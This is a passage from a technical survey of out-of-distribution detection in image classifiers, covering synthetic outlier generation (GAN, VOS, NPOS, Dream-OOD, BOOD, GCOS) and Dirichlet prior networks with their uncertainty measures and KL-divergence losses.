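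The generator and the classifier both reduce the divergence from uniform, so only the generator and the discriminator have opposing objectives. At test time, the detector uses only the classifier and thresholds its maximum probability as before.

The next table gives the share of OOD images that Lee and colleagues' VGG-13 rejected at a 95% true positive rate. As before, each classifier's collected outliers were the other classifier's training images.

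| Labelled data | OOD test set | Cross-entropy | Confidence loss, collected outliers | Joint training with the GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | TinyImageNet | 49.0% | 100.0% | 99.0% |
| SVHN | LSUN | 46.3% | 100.0% | 98.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 13.6% | 9.9% | 35.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN | 14.0% | 10.5% | 39.1% |

On CIFAR-10, where house numbers had failed as outliers, joint training clearly improved detection without any extra data, and accuracy rose from 80.1% to 81.4%. Lee and colleagues write that joint training beats collected outliers in general, but in their results on SVHN, the collected outliers did slightly better. The CIFAR-10 detector still accepted about 61% of LSUN images. Images from an ordinary GAN, without the added term, often helped too, but never as much as joint training.

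### Whether training converges, and where

Lee and colleagues state that their algorithm must converge because it steadily decreases the objective. This is wrong, since the discriminator's step increases the objective. Training two players with opposite goals can fail to converge. For example, if one player adjusts $a$ to lower the product $ab$, the other adjusts $b$ to raise it, and they take turns making small gradient steps, the pair $(a, b)$ circles the balance point (0, 0) without ever reaching it. GAN training doesn't have to behave like this, but nothing in the algorithm prevents it.

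Even if training converges, it may converge to a poor solution. Suppose that any input could occur in the training data, that each input has only one possible label, and that the generator copies the training distribution exactly. The best discriminator then outputs 0.5 everywhere. With ten classes and $\gamma = 1$, the mixture formula for the confidence loss shows that the best classifier gives every input a probability of 0.55 for its correct class. The divergence from uniform is 0.45 for every input, so moving the generator's samples would not lower its loss. All three networks are at an optimum, yet the outliers are indistinguishable from the data. Lee and colleagues' detection results suggest that their runs reached a better solution, although their MNIST generator still produced some images that looked like new digits.

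They also expected, more tentatively, that uncertainty learned at the edge of the data would spread to the rest of the input space. As described earlier, Vernekar and colleagues found confident predictions far beyond a ring of outliers placed around the data. Their explanation starts from the fact that a ReLU network's logits eventually change at constant rates along any straight line leading away from the data. If one of two logits grows faster than the other by 0.1 per unit of distance, a prediction that starts out uniform gives that class a probability of 0.98 after 40 units. This wouldn't happen if both logits grew at exactly the same rate, but training on outliers near the data doesn't ensure that.

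The argument applies less directly to images, because pixel values are bounded and a line cannot extend forever. Vernekar and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that high confidence needs only a large enough gap between logits, which can occur at a finite distance. Lee and colleagues' two-dimensional experiment is also weak support for their claim. Its successful outliers filled a broad area around the clusters, whereas the generator is meant to produce a thin layer at the edge.

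### Generated samples that miss part of the boundary

Lee and colleagues showed generated points lying all around two clusters in the plane. Vernekar and colleagues object that Lee and colleagues had already trained the classifier in this demonstration on outliers from the area around the clusters, so it already contained the information that the generator was supposed to find.

Vernekar and colleagues repeated the experiment with an untrained classifier. After much tuning, the generated points lay close to the clusters but covered only part of their edge, and they varied too little to improve detection. The added term probably contributes to this because an ordinary classifier is uncertain between two clusters and confident on their outer sides, so the term favours samples in between. The outer sides then receive few outliers, and the classifier stays confident there.

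Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that the generated images were not varied enough. In an extra experiment, they penalised similarity among these images. With the penalty, the CIFAR-10 classifier rejected 49.1% of LSUN images, up from 39.1%, but 13.2% of SVHN images, down from 25.4%.

Sricharan and Srivastava (2018), in *Building robust classifiers through generation of confident out of distribution examples*, reversed the generator's objective. They train a GAN to generate images that are away from the training data but that the classifier still classifies with confidence, and then train the classifier to be uncertain about them. This directly targets the classifier's mistakes, including those on the outer sides.

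In *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019) kept their reject class for the outliers but replaced the GAN with a conditional variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a short code, and its decoder reconstructs the image from the code and the class label. For MNIST, the code has 8 numbers and the image 784 pixels, so the decoder's possible outputs for each class form an 8-dimensional surface in a 784-dimensional space.

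They generated outliers off this surface and on it. For those off the surface, they computed the decoder's derivatives at a training image, which give the 8 directions along the surface. They then moved the image a random distance in a direction perpendicular to all 8. For those on the surface, at the edge of the data, they fitted a Gaussian to the codes of each class, sampled codes at the distance that encloses 95% of the training codes, and decoded them.

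For a classifier of MNIST digits, the new method accepted 1.6% of handwritten letters at a 95% true positive rate, compared with 31.0% for Lee and colleagues' method. For a classifier of clothing images, it accepted 4.1% of digits, compared with 87.4%. But on a harder test, with digits 0 to 4 as the known classes and 5 to 9 as OOD, the new method accepted more of the OOD digits (23.0%) than Lee and colleagues' method (21.9%) or an ordinary classifier (18.2%). The two methods differ in their loss as well as their outliers, so better coverage of the boundary may not explain all the gains.

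Covering the boundary fully would take a lot of computation, since each MNIST image has 776 perpendicular directions. Vernekar and colleagues found that a few samples were enough, but they tested only small greyscale images.

### Perturbing each training image

*Uncertainty-Aware Deep Classifiers using Generative Models* (Sensoy, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) also started from the training images, partly to avoid mode collapse, a common failure in which a GAN produces only a few kinds of image. Perturbing every training image separately guarantees at least as much variety as the data has.

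Their method encodes an image with a variational autoencoder, adds Gaussian noise to the code and decodes the result. A small network sets the amount of noise and is trained with two discriminators. The noise should be small enough that the first discriminator cannot distinguish perturbed codes from real ones, but large enough that the second can classify the decoded images as generated. The resulting outliers resemble the training images in content but differ visibly from them. The classifier trained on them outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and the detection score is the entropy of that distribution's mean.

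Sensoy and colleagues trained on the first five classes of each dataset and tested on the other five. On MNIST, their AUROC was 96.5%, essentially the same as the 96.6% they measured for Lee and colleagues' method. On CIFAR-10, they reached 77.5%, the best of the methods they compared. So a GAN can work well on simple images, even if it leaves gaps in the boundary. Oberdiek, Fink and Rottmann (2022) continued this work on GANs in *UQGAN*, aiming to capture uncertainty from both overlapping classes and unfamiliar inputs.

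### Sampling outliers in feature space

*VOS* (virtual outlier synthesis; Du, Wang and colleagues, 2022) generates outliers as feature vectors, the values in the layer just before the logits, rather than as whole images. This is enough if the outliers only have to train the last part of the classifier.

VOS stores about 1,000 recent feature vectors per class and fits a Gaussian to each class, with one covariance matrix shared by all classes. It draws 10,000 points from each Gaussian and keeps the least likely one as an outlier. The final layer turns this vector into logits, and a small extra network converts their energy into a probability of being in-distribution. The training loss raises that probability for real data and lowers it for the outliers.

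If the features are Gaussian, the one-in-10,000 outliers lie only about a quarter further from the mean than ordinary training examples. In a 128-dimensional Gaussian, a typical point lies about 11.3 standard deviations from the mean, and the least likely of 10,000 points lies at about 14.

Du and colleagues tested VOS on CIFAR-10 against six OOD datasets. With the threshold set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images, VOS accepted 24.9% of OOD images with one network architecture and 22.5% with another. Lee and colleagues' GAN method accepted 37.3% and 83.7%, and a network trained with plain cross-entropy and scored by its maximum probability accepted 51.1% and 48.7%. The GAN method's results depended heavily on the architecture, at least when Du and colleagues trained it.

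They also tested object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one photograph. VOS had an AUROC of 88.7% on objects from unknown classes, compared with 83.7% for the GAN. Using Gaussian noise in feature space as outliers gave 86.0%, so a careful choice of outliers was not necessary for much of the benefit. Using real photographs as outliers gave 90.2%, slightly better than VOS.

Tao, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS), dropped the assumption that features are Gaussian. They measure how far each training example is from its $k$-th nearest neighbour in feature space and select the most isolated examples, which probably lie near the edge of the data. They add Gaussian noise to each selected example several times and keep the noisy copy farthest from the training data. But some of the resulting outliers can still lie among the training examples,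 according to *OVOR* (2024), a paper on learning new classes over time.

Tao and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP, a large model pre-trained on images and their captions, to classify 100 ImageNet classes. NPOS accepted 5.8% of OOD images on average, compared with 19.2% for VOS and 41.9% for ordinary fine-tuning with the maximum probability. Later results with a weaker classifier show that much of this success depends on the pre-trained features.

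### Turning features into images with diffusion models

A feature vector sampled by VOS or NPOS may not correspond to any possible image. Diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, can turn such vectors into images. Training on these images can then update all of the classifier's layers.

Dream-OOD, introduced in 2023, uses a text-to-image diffusion model to generate outlier images. It trains an image encoder to place each training image near the text embedding of its class name, so that the diffusion model can accept image features in place of text. It then samples vectors from regions where training features are rare, and the diffusion model decodes them into images. *BOOD* (Liao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes this procedure and builds on it.

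BOOD moves each training feature step by step in the direction that most increases the classification loss and counts the steps until the predicted class changes. The features that need the fewest steps lie closest to a boundary between classes. BOOD pushes these features a few steps past the boundary and decodes the results.

Liao and colleagues compared the main ways of generating outliers, using five OOD datasets for CIFAR-100 and four for ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The table gives average results, with the share of OOD images accepted at a 95% true positive rate.

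| Method | CIFAR-100, OOD accepted | CIFAR-100, AUROC | ImageNet-100, OOD accepted | ImageNet-100, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers, maximum probability | 80.2% | 76.5% | 48.1% | 90.0% |
| GAN (Lee and colleagues) | 87.4% | 69.2% | 85.4% | 67.0% |
| VOS | 74.0% | 79.5% | 49.0% | 90.0% |
| NPOS | 46.7% | 85.9% | 44.0% | 89.0% |
| Dream-OOD | 40.3% | 90.2% | 38.8% | 92.0% |
| BOOD | 10.7% | 97.4% | 35.4% | 92.4% |

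Training with the GAN's outliers worked worse than training with none, and it cut CIFAR-100 accuracy from 79.0% to 70.1%. Lee and colleagues' original scores are therefore mostly of historical interest. BOOD's large lead on CIFAR-100 almost disappears on ImageNet-100, where the images are larger and more varied. Even on CIFAR-100, BOOD accepted 40.6% of the scene photographs in Places365, but at most 5.4% of the images in each of the other four datasets.

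NPOS accepted 44.0% of OOD images on ImageNet-100 here, but 5.8% in Tao and colleagues' experiment. The ordinary classifier was also less accurate here, at 87.6% compared with 94.6%. A better starting network can therefore matter more than the choice of generator.

### Outliers that resemble the known classes

Most of these tests use OOD images that look very different from the training data. Karzanov and Detyniecki (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Outlier Synthesis* (GCOS), focus on harder cases, such as dog breeds absent from training but similar to the known ones. They generate feature vectors, as VOS does, but choose the direction and the distance separately.

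For each class, GCOS sets aside the directions in which the training features vary most, enough to explain about 90% of the variance, and creates outliers along the remaining directions. A short move along one of these reaches regions where training features almost never occur. GCOS starts at the class mean, finds the distances at which a point is as unusual as the 95th and 99th percentiles of a held-out set, and places an outlier at random between them. The training loss requires the outliers to have higher energy than the real data by a margin that adapts during training.

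Karzanov and Detyniecki tested on digits with their usual colours swapped, unseen dog breeds, defective industrial objects, and retinal photographs showing diseases absent from training. The table gives AUROCs, and all the methods in it use energy as the detection score. NCIS is a 2024 extension of Dream-OOD that samples its vectors with a more flexible model of the training data.

| Method | Digits | Dogs | Objects | Retinas | Average |
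|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No outliers | 85.6% | 88.4% | 94.9% | 69.7% | 84.6% |
| VOS | 94.7% | 99.3% | 80.4% | 70.5% | 86.2% |
| Dream-OOD | 96.0% | 79.0% | 94.7% | 73.4% | 85.8% |
| NCIS | 96.7% | 99.4% | 96.5% | 75.3% | 92.0% |
| GCOS | 99.5% | 99.6% | 95.6% | 79.2% | 93.5% |

Poorly placed outliers can make detection worse. VOS lowered the AUROC on defective objects by more than 14 points, and Dream-OOD lowered it on dogs by more than 9. GCOS improved on the classifier trained without outliers in every test, and it doesn't need to generate images. But NCIS was better on defective objects, accepting 3.1% of them at a 95% true positive rate, compared with 23.1% for GCOS. The retinal photographs were difficult for every method, and GCOS accepted 73% of those with unfamiliar diseases. The digit test is also an odd measure of success, since a new colour is only a covariate shift.

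BOOD places outliers near the boundaries between known classes. In their work on GCOS, Karzanov and Detyniecki argue for placing them away from those boundaries, on the far sides of the classes, where an ordinary classifier is confidently wrong. They did not include BOOD in their comparison, so the two approaches have yet to be compared on the same tests.

*Out-of-Distribution Object Detection in Street Scenes via Synthetic Outlier Exposure* (2026) adds synthetic objects to street photographs and trains an object detector to recognise them as unfamiliar. The results depended more on how accurately the added objects were annotated than on their number. The paper also notes that training on outliers works less well when they don't resemble the anomalies in the test images.

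## Dirichlet outputs and the kinds of uncertainty they separate

Malinin and Gales distinguish ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones by having the network output a distribution over vectors of class probabilities instead of a single vector. The mean of the distribution is the prediction, and the spread around the mean can show whether the input is unfamiliar.

### A distribution on a triangle

With three classes, every vector of class probabilities is a point in a triangle, the probability simplex. At each corner one class has a probability of one, along each edge one class has a probability of zero, and at the centre every class has one third. A Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to each point $\mu = (\mu_1, \dots, \mu_K)$ of the simplex:

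$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \,|\, \alpha) = \Gamma(\alpha_0) \prod_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\mu_c^{\alpha_c - 1}}{\Gamma(\alpha_c)}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \alpha_1 + \dots + \alpha_K.$$

The gamma function $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to all positive numbers, and the gamma terms make the density integrate to one. The concentration parameters $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$, which must all be positive, set the shape. Their sum $\alpha_0$ is called the precision and is unrelated to the precision in a precision-recall curve. The probability of class $c$ has mean $m = \alpha_c/\alpha_0$ and variance $m(1-m)/(\alpha_0+1)$, so for a given mean, a higher precision gives a narrower distribution.

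For example, Dir(1,1,1) and Dir(34,34,34) both have a mean of one third for each class. The density of Dir(1,1,1) is 2 everywhere in the triangle, while that of Dir(34,34,34) is about 84 at the centre and falls to zero at the edges. The standard deviation of each class probability is 0.24 in the flat distribution and 0.05 in the peaked one. When concentrations are below one, the density grows without limit towards the edges. Most of the probability mass of Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1) lies close to the corners and edges.

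In *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of such methods, Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021) explain how the concentration parameters relate to counts. If a Dirichlet describes someone's beliefs about the class probabilities, then observing a label of class $c$ adds one to $\alpha_c$. Someone who starts from Dir(1,1,1) and sees 33 labels of each class arrives at Dir(34,34,34). A neural network computes its concentration parameters from the input without counting labels, so they may or may not measure evidence.

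### The shape for each situation

Malinin and Gales want the network's Dirichlet to have one of three shapes, depending on the input:

- A sharp peak at a corner, such as Dir(100,1,1), for a familiar input with a clear label.
- A sharp peak at the centre, such as Dir(34,34,34), for a familiar input that could belong to any of the classes. The network is then confident that the label is unpredictable.
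- A flat distribution, Dir(1,1,1), for an unfamiliar input. Every vector of class probabilities is then equally plausible.

In the example of the euro coins and poker chips, the side that all the coins share would get the central peak and the chips would get the flat distribution. An input can also be ambiguous between only some of the classes. Malinin's doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment* (2019), therefore describes the goal for familiar inputs more generally, as a sharp peak wherever the true class probabilities lie. If two of three classes are equally likely and the third is impossible, the peak belongs at the middle of the edge between those two classes.

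Ulmer and colleagues illustrate these shapes with measurements of three species of iris. They trained a network with a Dirichlet output on petal lengths and widths and compared it with an ensemble of 50 ordinary networks. For a flower in the region where two species overlap, the Dirichlet's density lay between those two species. For a point far from all the flowers, the Dirichlet was almost flat, while the ensemble still assigned higher probability to two of the species. This is a single small example, and they caution that the shapes are idealised, because ordinary training does not reward a network for producing them.

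### Every softmax classifier already outputs a Dirichlet

A network needs no extra outputs to produce a Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales set each concentration to the exponential of a logit, $\alpha_c = \exp(z_c)$, which makes it positive. The mean is then

$$\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} = \frac{\exp(z_c)}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \exp(z_k)},$$

which is exactly the softmax. We can therefore read any ordinary classifier as a network that outputs a Dirichlet and reports only its mean.

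However, cross-entropy depends only on that mean. The logits (2, 1, 0) give concentrations of about (7.4, 2.7, 1.0) and a precision of 11.1. Subtracting 5 from every logit leaves the class probabilities and the loss unchanged but divides all the concentrations by about 148, which lowers the precision to 0.07. Ordinary training therefore leaves the precision undetermined, and its value in a trained classifier is a by-product of the architecture and the optimiser. The precision becomes meaningful only if the loss sets a target for the whole Dirichlet, usually a sharp one on labelled data and a flat one on outliers.

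Softmax uses only the $K-1$ independent differences between a classifier's $K$ logits. The precision also depends on their overall level. Its logarithm, $\ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$, is the same quantity that energy-based detectors threshold. Malinin also shows that a network could output the mean and the precision separately. This would resemble a classifier with an added output for the probability that an input is in-distribution, which he describes as an ad hoc version of a prior network.

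### Data, distributional and model uncertainty

Bayesian methods also aim for a distribution over predictions, but they get it from uncertainty about the network's weights $\theta$. In practice, they draw several sets of weights that fit the training data $\mathcal{D}$ and compare the predictions. Monte Carlo dropout, a version that takes less computation, runs one network many times with random units switched off. Each run gives a point in the triangle, and the points should cluster for familiar inputs and scatter for unfamiliar ones. Malinin and Gales argue that this behaviour is hard to guarantee in large networks. In a single run, a prior network is meant to output the distribution that such points would be drawn from.

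To show how the two approaches fit together, they add a factor for the Dirichlet to the usual Bayesian formula:

$$P(y|x, \mathcal{D}) = \iint \underbrace{P(y|\mu)}_{\text{data}} \; \underbrace{p(\mu|x,\theta)}_{\text{distributional}} \; \underbrace{p(\theta|\mathcal{D})}_{\text{model}} \; d\mu \, d\theta.$$

The first factor represents data uncertainty, since the label can remain unpredictable even if the class probabilities $\mu$ are known. The second represents distributional uncertainty, the spread of the Dirichlet for this input. The third represents model uncertainty, or doubt about which weights are right, and it shrinks as the training set grows. The factors also affect one another. For instance, if the weights are very uncertain, the Dirichlet they produce is uncertain too.

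The integral over all possible weights is infeasible to compute, so Malinin and Gales train one network and treat its weights $\hat\theta$ as certain, which removes the third factor. A second training run might give a flat Dirichlet where the first gave a sharp peak, but this cannot be detected from a single network. This matters most in regions with neither labelled data nor outliers, where the training loss sets no target. An ensemble of prior networks could measure the disagreement, but would require training and running several networks.

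An anonymous reviewer of Malinin and Gales' paper objected that using a single set of weights removes the hierarchy the formula had just introduced, leaving "very little to do with Bayes here". The reviewer also pointed out that the class prediction reduces to a softmax. Both points are correct. The spread of the Dirichlet can still be a useful detection score, but the training and the results have to justify it, since the Bayesian formula no longer does.

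### Putting numbers on the spread

Several measures of uncertainty have exact formulas for a Dirichlet, so a detector can compute them without drawing samples. The entropy of the mean prediction, or predictive entropy, measures total uncertainty:

$$H_{\text{total}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} \ln \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}.$$

The expected entropy is the average entropy of the vectors $\mu$ that the Dirichlet would produce, and Malinin and Gales use it to measure data uncertainty. Its formula follows from a standard result, $\mathbb{E}[\ln \mu_c] = \psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0)$, where the digamma function $\psi$ is the derivative of $\ln \Gamma$. The entropy contains $\mu_c \ln \mu_c$ rather than $\ln \mu_c$. Multiplying the density by the extra $\mu_c$ has the same effect as raising $\alpha_c$ by one, apart from a constant factor of $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$. This gives

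$$H_{\text{data}} = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} \left[\psi(\alpha_c + 1) - \psi(\alpha_0 + 1)\right].$$

The difference $I = H_{\text{total}} - H_{\text{data}}$ is the mutual information between the label and $\mu$, and it measures distributional uncertainty. It is how much we expect to learn about $\mu$ from seeing the label. One new label raises the mean probability of its class from 0.33 to 0.50 under Dir(1,1,1), but only to 0.34 under Dir(34,34,34).

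Differential entropy measures how evenly the density covers the simplex:

$$h = -\ln \Gamma(\alpha_0) + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \Big\{ (\alpha_k - 1)\big[\psi(\alpha_0) - \psi(\alpha_k)\big] + \ln \Gamma(\alpha_k) \Big\}.$$

Unlike ordinary entropy, differential entropy can be negative. It reaches its maximum when the Dirichlet is flat, and it doesn't split into a data part and a distributional part.

The difference between digamma values at whole numbers is a sum of reciprocals, so the expected entropies are easy to check by hand. The expected entropy is 1/2 + 1/3 = 0.833 for Dir(1,1,1) and 1/35 + 1/36 + … + 1/102 = 1.089 for Dir(34,34,34). The predictive entropy is $\ln 3 = 1.099$ for both. The next table adds a confident prediction for comparison.

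| Dirichlet | Situation | Predictive entropy | Expected entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(100,1,1) | Confident | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.0083 | −7.25 |
| Dir(34,34,34) | Ambiguous | 1.099 | 1.089 | 0.0097 | −3.45 |
| Dir(1,1,1) | Unfamiliar | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 | −0.69 |

Predictive entropy does not distinguish the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one, but mutual information is about 27 times as high for the unfamiliar input, which also has the highest differential entropy.

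These formulas work for any classifier's logits, but the results mean little if training has left the precision undetermined. Subtracting 5 from each of the logits (2, 1, 0) raises the mutual information from 0.08 to 0.78 without changing the predicted probabilities.

The names of the two parts can also be misleading. The unfamiliar input in the table has an expected entropy of 0.833, which the decomposition counts as data uncertainty. But a flat Dirichlet is supposed to represent complete uncertainty about the class probabilities, including whether the label is ambiguous at all. The 0.833 is only an average over all possible class probabilities. Ulmer and colleagues report a similar criticism of the decomposition, that a model early in training is also very uncertain about how much data uncertainty there is.

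### Equal precision does not mean equal spread

Using the precision $\alpha_0$ alone might be simpler, and Malinin derives a result that supports it. The expected KL divergence between two vectors drawn from the same Dirichlet is exactly $(K-1)/\alpha_0$, so this measure of disagreement ranks inputs in the reverse order of their precision.

Nandy, Hsu and Lee (2020), in *Towards Maximizing the Representation Gap between In-Domain & Out-of-Distribution Examples*, show that two Dirichlet distributions with the same precision can differ in other measures of spread. They compare Dir(34,34,34) with Dir(0.01,0.01,101.98), which both have a precision of 102. The mutual information is 0.0097 for the first and 0.0008 for the second, and the differential entropy is −3.45 for the first and −199.1 for the second. Nearly all of the second distribution's density is in one corner of the simplex, where the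 probability of the leading class has a standard deviation of about 0.001. The expected KL divergence is 0.0196 for both distributions.

Nandy and colleagues conclude from this that if training gives ambiguous and confident inputs the same total precision, the ambiguous ones still get a flatter Dirichlet, which makes them easier to confuse with unfamiliar inputs. The problem is worse with many classes. In their example with 100 classes, the mutual information is 0.02 when one class has nearly all the precision and 0.23 when the classes share it equally. The second value is more than half the 0.42 of the flat Dirichlet for 100 classes.

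### Choosing a measure

Total uncertainty is the natural choice for finding misclassified inputs, because any source of uncertainty can lead to a wrong prediction. Malinin and Gales' results are consistent with this. On MNIST, their prior network detected its errors with an AUROC of 99.0% using the maximum probability, 98.6% using mutual information and 92.9% using differential entropy. On CIFAR-10, the same measures gave 92.2%, 92.1% and 90.9%, and an ordinary network using the maximum probability did about as well, at 92.4%.

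In theory, mutual information and differential entropy should detect OOD inputs better because they exclude or reduce the effect of overlapping classes, but the gain on standard images was tiny. The next table gives AUROCs for networks that classify CIFAR-10. The prior network used CIFAR-100 images as outliers.

| OOD test set | Ordinary network, predictive entropy | Prior network, predictive entropy | Prior network, mutual information | Prior network, differential entropy |
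|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 90.8% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 98.5% |
| LSUN | 91.4% | 94.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| TinyImageNet | 88.7% | 94.3% | 94.3% | 94.6% |

Using the entropy of the mean prediction gives nearly all of the improvement, and a classifier trained with the confidence loss also provides this measure. These results are therefore good evidence for training on outliers but weak evidence for using a Dirichlet. Malinin and Gales attribute the small differences between measures to the data, since the classes in CIFAR-10 rarely overlap. A Dirichlet should help when many in-distribution inputs are ambiguous.

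They first tested this with three clusters of points in the plane. When the clusters were well separated, the entropy of the mean and the differential entropy were both low on the data and high elsewhere. They then widened the clusters until the classes overlapped heavily. According to Malinin's thesis, the average entropy of the true class probabilities was 0.002 for the separate clusters and 0.706 for the overlapping ones, out of a possible 1.099. The entropy of the mean was now high both among the data and far from it, but the differential entropy was still low across the data and high elsewhere.

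### Digits under heavy noise

In the second test, Malinin and Gales trained networks on MNIST digits and tried to detect Omniglot images, which show handwritten characters from many alphabets. They drew the prior network's outliers from a simple generative model of the digits, whose variance they increased so that the samples would lie near the edge of the data. To make the digits ambiguous, they added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 3 in both training and evaluation. The pixel values range only from −1 to 1, so this noise hides much of the digit.

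| Network and measure | AUROC without noise | AUROC with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, predictive entropy | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, predictive entropy | 98.8% | 58.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout, mutual information | 99.3% | 79.1% |
| Prior network, predictive entropy | 100.0% | 51.8% |
| Prior network, mutual information | 99.5% | 22.3% |
| Prior network, differential entropy | 100.0% | 99.8% |

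As expected, the noise made predictive entropy nearly useless for separating digits from Omniglot characters, because the network's predictions on digits became uncertain too. Differential entropy was almost unaffected. The prior network's logits therefore contained information for separating the two that was missing from the class probabilities.

The result for mutual information is harder to reconcile with the theory, because the two kinds of uncertainty were roughly reversed. An AUROC of 22.3% is far worse than guessing, and it means that a noisy digit usually had higher mutual information than an Omniglot character. Malinin and Gales use mutual information to measure "distributional uncertainty", so by their own measure the digits the network had trained on were less familiar to it than characters from other alphabets. Predictive entropy was about equally high for both kinds of image,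 so the expected entropy, their measure of data uncertainty, must have tended to be lower for the ambiguous digits.

A network with the intended shapes, a central peak for noisy digits and a flat Dirichlet for Omniglot, would be unlikely to produce this pattern. Both measures would have worked, as they do for Dir(34,34,34) and Dir(1,1,1). Concentrations below one are a likely explanation. Nandy and colleagues calculate that Dir(0.1,0.1,0.1) has a mutual information of 0.84 and a differential entropy of −13.0. It is more uncertain than the flat Dirichlet by mutual information but much less uncertain by differential entropy. If the noisy digits had Dirichlets like this, with the density near the corners and edges, differential entropy would detect Omniglot well, but mutual information would wrongly rank the noisy digits as more uncertain than the Omniglot images.

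In *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (2019), Malinin and Gales found a fault in their original loss that fits this explanation. For an ambiguous input, the loss pulls the Dirichlet towards several corners at once, which lowers its precision and can make the density highest at the corners instead of the centre, where the peak was intended. On overlapping clusters in the plane, a network trained with that loss had higher mutual information along class boundaries than far from the data. Reversing the KL divergence in the loss corrected this on the same clusters.

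The 99.8% result therefore shows that a Dirichlet output can separate ambiguous inputs from unfamiliar ones, but probably not through the intended shapes. Differential entropy's success on the overlapping clusters doesn't confirm those shapes either, because a low value can come from a central peak or from density near the edges. The anonymous reviewer had also complained that ordinary networks already did well on MNIST against Omniglot and that the results had no error bars. Adding noise made the task much harder, but the noisy results have no error bars either.

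Nandy and colleagues later obtained the opposite pattern on purpose by training a network to give unfamiliar inputs concentrations below one, so that the density would lie near the corners and edges of the simplex. With CIFAR-10 as in-distribution data and TinyImageNet as OOD, mutual information had an AUROC of 99.0% and differential entropy had 6.0%. The right measure for detection therefore depends on which Dirichlet shapes the training actually produced.

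## Loss functions for Dirichlet prior networks

A Dirichlet prior network outputs a distribution over class probabilities, but its training set gives only one label per image, so the designer of the loss has to choose the target Dirichlet by hand. Malinin and Gales proposed one loss in 2018 and a second in 2019, and Nandy and colleagues proposed a third in 2020. The losses differ most in the output they train the network to give for ambiguous in-distribution inputs, the case that motivated the Dirichlet output.

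### Forward KL: sharp targets for labels, a flat one for outliers

The 2018 loss of Malinin and Gales minimises the KL divergence between a target Dirichlet and the network's output $\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))$. With the outlier weight $\gamma$ that they added a year later, it is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim P_{\text{in}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(t^{(y)}) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\right] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P_{\text{out}}}\left[\mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1) \,\|\, \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha(x))\big)\right].$$

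The loss uses the forward KL divergence, which takes the target distribution as its first argument. For outliers, the target is the flat Dirichlet. For a labelled image, the target $t^{(y)}$ has a large concentration parameter only for the correct class.

The target must also give the wrong classes some concentration, because a Dirichlet doesn't allow concentrations of zero, and targets with concentrations close to zero are hard to train on. Malinin and Gales therefore smoothed the labels by fixing the target's precision and giving each wrong class a small mean probability $\varepsilon$, which leaves $1-(K-1)\varepsilon$ for the correct class. With ten classes, a precision of 100 and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the target has a concentration of 91 for the correct class and 1 for each of the others. In their 2019 paper, they wrote the targets more simply, as $\beta + 1$ for the correct class and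 1 for each wrong one, where $\beta$ is typically 100.

The divergence between two Dirichlets has an exact formula, so training needs no sampling. The formula's derivative with respect to $\alpha_c$ is

$$\big[\psi(\alpha_c) - \psi(\alpha_0)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{target}}[\ln \mu_c],$$

where $\psi$ is again the digamma function. The bracket is the average of $\ln \mu_c$ under the network's own Dirichlet. Training under the forward loss therefore adjusts the concentrations until the average log-probability of each class matches the target's.

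Malinin and Gales generated the outliers for MNIST with factor analysis, a model that draws 50 random numbers and maps them linearly to pixels. They used CIFAR-100 images as outliers for CIFAR-10, and CIFAR-10 images as outliers for SVHN. They set the target precision to 1,000 for MNIST and SVHN and to 100 for CIFAR-10. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, they also added ordinary cross-entropy to the loss on labelled images.

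The CIFAR-10 network detected SVHN images with an AUROC of 98.5%, compared with 90.8% for a plain network. On held-out CIFAR-100 images, which come from the same source as its training outliers, its AUROC was 95.8%, compared with 87.2% for the plain network. Its classification error was 8.5%, slightly above the plain network's 8.0%. The SVHN classifier had AUROCs of at least 99.8% on four sets of photographs, compared with 93% to 95% for the plain network.

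The MNIST network also flagged Semeion, another dataset of handwritten digits, as OOD with an AUROC of 99.7%, compared with 92.9% for the plain network. Semeion differs from MNIST mainly in having no border around its digits, which fill the whole image. This counts as successful OOD detection, but a user would probably want a digit classifier to read those digits.

### Forward KL averages the target densities

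Suppose that an input could belong to any of several classes, and that class $c$ is correct with probability $p_c$. Different copies of the input then have different labels, and the loss averages over them. Writing $D_c$ for the target Dirichlet of class $c$ and $q$ for the network's output, the average forward loss is

$$\sum_c p_c\, \mathrm{KL}(D_c \,\|\, q) = -\int \Big[\sum_c p_c D_c(\mu)\Big] \ln q(\mu)\, d\mu + \text{const}.$$

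The output $q$ appears only in the integral, alongside a weighted sum of the target densities, so the network has to fit that sum as a single target. When two classes are equally likely, the sum has a peak in each of two corners of the simplex and is almost zero in between.

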